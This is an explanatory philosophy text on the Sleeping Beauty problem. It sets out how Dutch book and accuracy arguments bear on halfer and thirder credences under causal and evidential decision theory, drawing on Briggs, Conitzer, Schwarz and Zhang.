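Briggs concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. An argument about accuracy leads to the same pairing. Suppose Beauty is penalized by the square of the difference between her credence in heads and the truth value of heads, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. With credence x, her expected penalty is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x² if she adds the penalties for the two tails wakings, and 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x² if she averages them. The expected penalty is lowest at x = 1/3 if she adds them and at x = 1/2 if she averages them. Briggs thinks causalists should add the penalties, because being wrong at one waking does not cause Beauty to be wrong at the other. Evidentialists should average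 them, because being wrong at one waking is conclusive evidence that she is wrong at both, so counting the error twice would exaggerate its importance.

Briggs admits that letting someone's opinion about a coin depend on her theory of choice mixes practical with theoretical rationality, but replies that Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability have always mixed the two.

*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) defends a credence of 1/3 in heads by having Beauty maximise the growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion) instead of its expected value. If she bets on tails at even odds and stakes the same fraction of her money at each waking, her wealth grows fastest when that fraction is a third. The Kelly criterion prescribes the same stake for a single bet on an event with probability 2/3. However, the calculation gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts both of the bets she makes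 if the coin lands tails. A halfer who treats her present stake as evidence of her other stake would do the same calculation, so the growth rate shows at what odds Beauty should bet but not what her credence is.

### Separating the credence from the theory

If Beauty could bet only once, CDT and EDT would agree about the value of the bet, and a sure loss could count against her credences alone. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, construct such a case by having someone tell her that it is Monday. On Lewis's view, her credence in heads was twice her credence in Monday with tails, so she should now raise her credence in heads to 2/3. Suppose that on Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. On Monday, after she learns the day, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $30 on heads. She has spent $35 and will collect $30 however the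 coin landed. Because she gets Monday's offer only once, accepting it is no evidence of another purchase, so she accepts under both EDT and CDT.

A halfer can avoid this loss by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. Briggs favours this version of the halfer view. Its supporters, known as double halfers, hold that Beauty should revise her credence in heads only when she learns something about what the world is like, not when she merely learns where in it she is.

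Michael Titelbaum showed that this rule has an odd consequence, using a case called Technicolor Beauty. A friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The coin and the die give four equally likely combinations. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out the one in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Only one of the remaining three has heads, so the double halfer's credence in heads drops to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect. Yet the colour seems irrelevant to the coin, and thirders give the same answer with or without the paper. Briggs treats this as a weak reason to prefer thirding, and therefore CDT.

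### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof covers cases in which Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that if her information can vary from one waking to the next, Beauty may lose money by following EDT, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In his version, Beauty wakes on both days regardless of the coins, again with no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another has "grey" on one side and "opposite" on the other. If it lands on "grey", Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is white if Monday's was black, and black if Monday's was white. The bookmaker offers these bets:

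- Before the experiment, a ticket that costs $20 and pays $42 if the coin lands on "grey".
- Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, a ticket that costs $24 and pays $33 if the coin landed on "opposite".

| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | Early ticket | Waking tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
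| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

The early ticket has an expected profit of $1, so she buys it under either theory. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last row, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. The coin landed on "opposite" in two of them. Halfers and thirders agree about these credences, because each remaining row contains two wakings, exactly one of them in a white room. John Pittard has argued that halfers should keep their credence at 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty, but Conitzer shows that a rule that gives 1/2 in that case still gives 1/3 for each row in this one.

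If Beauty follows EDT, she reasons as follows:

1. Apart from the colour, a black room would present her with exactly the same choice. If she buys the ticket now, she very probably buys it in a black room as well.
2. If the coin landed on "opposite", she therefore buys two tickets and gains $18.
3. If it landed on "grey", she buys only this one and loses $24.
4. Buying is worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24, or $4, and refusing is worth nothing, so she buys.

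She would reason the same way in a black room, and she loses $2 however the coins land. Under CDT, she counts only the ticket in front of her. Its expected value is 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24, or −$2, so she refuses it.

By her credences before the experiment, buying a ticket in every white or black room has an expected loss of 0.5 × $24 − 0.5 × $18, or $3. Conitzer compares her mistake to drawing a conclusion from a biased sample. In a white room, she counts the gain from the tickets she would buy in black rooms, but seeing white walls has already ruled out the only possibility in which a black-room ticket loses money.

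An evidentialist could avoid the loss by denying that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Beauty would then calculate as a causalist does. Conitzer finds this denial implausible. By analogy, he argues that someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly should become more confident that she also treats people on her right kindly, unless he knows of a relevant difference between the two sides. Even if Beauty could sometimes have a reason to treat the rooms differently, Conitzer needs only one case in which she has none, and he imagines one where a neurological examination has shown that a room's colour does not affect how she decides.

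The connection need not be perfect. At these stakes, EDT recommends buying if supposing that she buys now, rather than refuses, raises her probability of buying in a black room by more than 1/3, for example from 0.3 to 0.7.

The loss also does not depend on amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have in a black room. Under EDT, both buy the ticket and their account loses $2. Conitzer is more cautious about this version because it resembles the Prisoners' Dilemma, but points out that the two people want the same thing, unlike the prisoners.

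This argument has an advantage over the blackmailer's letter about termites, because the two sides agree about Beauty's credences at every stage and no message predicts her response. But it applies only when a choice is evidence about other choices like it. An evidentialist might disregard that evidence and still treat a choice as evidence about predictors and genes, though Conitzer doubts that anyone could separate the two kinds of evidence coherently.

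Causalists have a similar problem. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT, in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Since Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for halfers who follow CDT, the paper argues that the two Dutch books together count against CDT itself. It attributes the problem to CDT's letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect her decision. Kment gives a similar diagnosis of Ahmed's bet on the past. If both this argument and Conitzer's succeed, each of the four combinations of credence and theory is open to a sure loss in some version of the problem, so immunity to Dutch books cannot be the reason for preferring one of them.

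### A game against a twin

Schwarz denies that Hitchcock's kind of loss shows anyone to be irrational. In a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he compares Beauty's situation to a game for two people. Each has a box, and a fair coin determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens her box keeps any money in it, but pays $40 if it is empty. She must also pay $40 if the other player opens an empty box. Her average results are:

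| | The other player opens | The other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open | −$10 | +$10 |
| Do not open | −$20 | $0 |

Opening the box leaves her $10 better off whatever the other player does. If the other player is her clone and is certain to make the same choice, CDT still recommends opening the box, while EDT recommends leaving it shut.

Schwarz then lets her buy a ticket beforehand for $65 that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. Its expected value is $70, so she should buy it. If she and her clone then follow CDT, she loses $5 either way. When the boxes are full, she wins $60 but loses the $65 she paid for the ticket. When they are empty, she pays $80 and makes a $75 profit on the ticket. Players who follow EDT gain an average of $5.

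Beauty faces the same payoffs if she buys a ticket on tails for $65 on Sunday and each waking bet costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT accepts every bet and loses $5. Schwarz thinks she should accept, because given that she also bets at her other waking, refusing now would leave her with an average loss of $15. He concludes that Beauty is in a Newcomb problem, and he defends her as two-boxers defend themselves, by arguing that she had worse opportunities. The CDT follower in the game is unlucky that her partner also follows CDT, since she would have gained $15 on average with a partner who followed EDT.

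This version of the opportunity reply is weaker for Beauty than for the player with a clone, because her partner is herself and her own theory recommended the bet that spoils her opportunities. A commenter on the post points out that, on Sunday, planning to bet at every waking is clearly worse than planning never to bet. Once Beauty has bought the ticket, she would gain $5 on average by never betting but is certain to lose $5 by betting every time, so she would pay up to $10 to have someone refuse the bets for her. Schwarz answers, as he does about Newcomb Insurance, that she controls only her present choice.

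The comparison also limits what causalists can gain from Briggs's result. If Beauty becomes a thirder, she values each of Hitchcock's waking bets at 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, or about −$6.67, and refuses it. In the clone case, both players take part however the coin lands, so nobody disputes that each player's credence should be 1/2, yet CDT leads to the same loss. Thirding therefore does not change the feature of CDT that makes the clones lose money.

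### Keeping one half and giving up CDT

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Hitchcock's bets, arguing that 1/2 is the correct credence and that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

Part of Zhang's case does not depend on betting. Thirders point out that only a third of wakings follow heads, but Zhang thinks they confuse how much an outcome counts with how likely it is. If a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of all winnings come from heads, even though the coin is fair. Zhang also rejects Elga's claim that learning it is Monday should leave heads and tails equally likely. That would be right if Beauty knew nobody had tossed the coin yet, but in the original story the researchers toss it on Sunday.

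Zhang then raises three objections to using CDT here. One is that CDT suits problems in which the other relevant events have already happened, like the filling of Newcomb's boxes. When Beauty wakes, it is more likely to be Monday than Tuesday, and on Monday her other choice is still to come. But CDT also holds fixed any future events that the agent cannot influence, and Beauty's choice on Monday does not influence what she does on Tuesday after losing her memory.

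Another objection is that the loss is not certain, because Beauty can foresee it and decline to take part. If she expects to accept Hitchcock's waking bet on both days, accepting is worth −$4.85 and refusing −$4.95, so she should stay out of the experiment. She could do that if leaving were free. But if the bookmaker charged her $4 to leave, CDT would recommend paying, and she would lose $4 for certain when she could have refused every bet and lost nothing. She would then be like the buyer who pays to avoid the Adversarial Offer.

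Finally, Zhang imagines that Beauty wakes 100 times if the coin lands tails. Under CDT, a halfer would still accept each bet, and on tails her waking bets would lose $990. Zhang thinks that more wakings make her choices more likely to differ, which should favour CDT, yet following the theory's advice loses her more money. But CDT gives this advice even if she is certain she will choose the same way every time, just as it does to the player with a clone. The larger loss makes the advice harder to accept, but a causalist who agrees with Schwarz about two wakings has no reason to disagree about 100.

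A halfer who follows EDT refuses Hitchcock's waking bet however many times she wakes, so Zhang considers EDT better suited to the problem and 1/2 the right answer. But switching to EDT does not protect Zhang's own version of the halfer view. Like Lewis, Zhang holds that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Beauty would therefore buy both tickets in the example based on Draper and Pust's argument and lose $5 under either theory.
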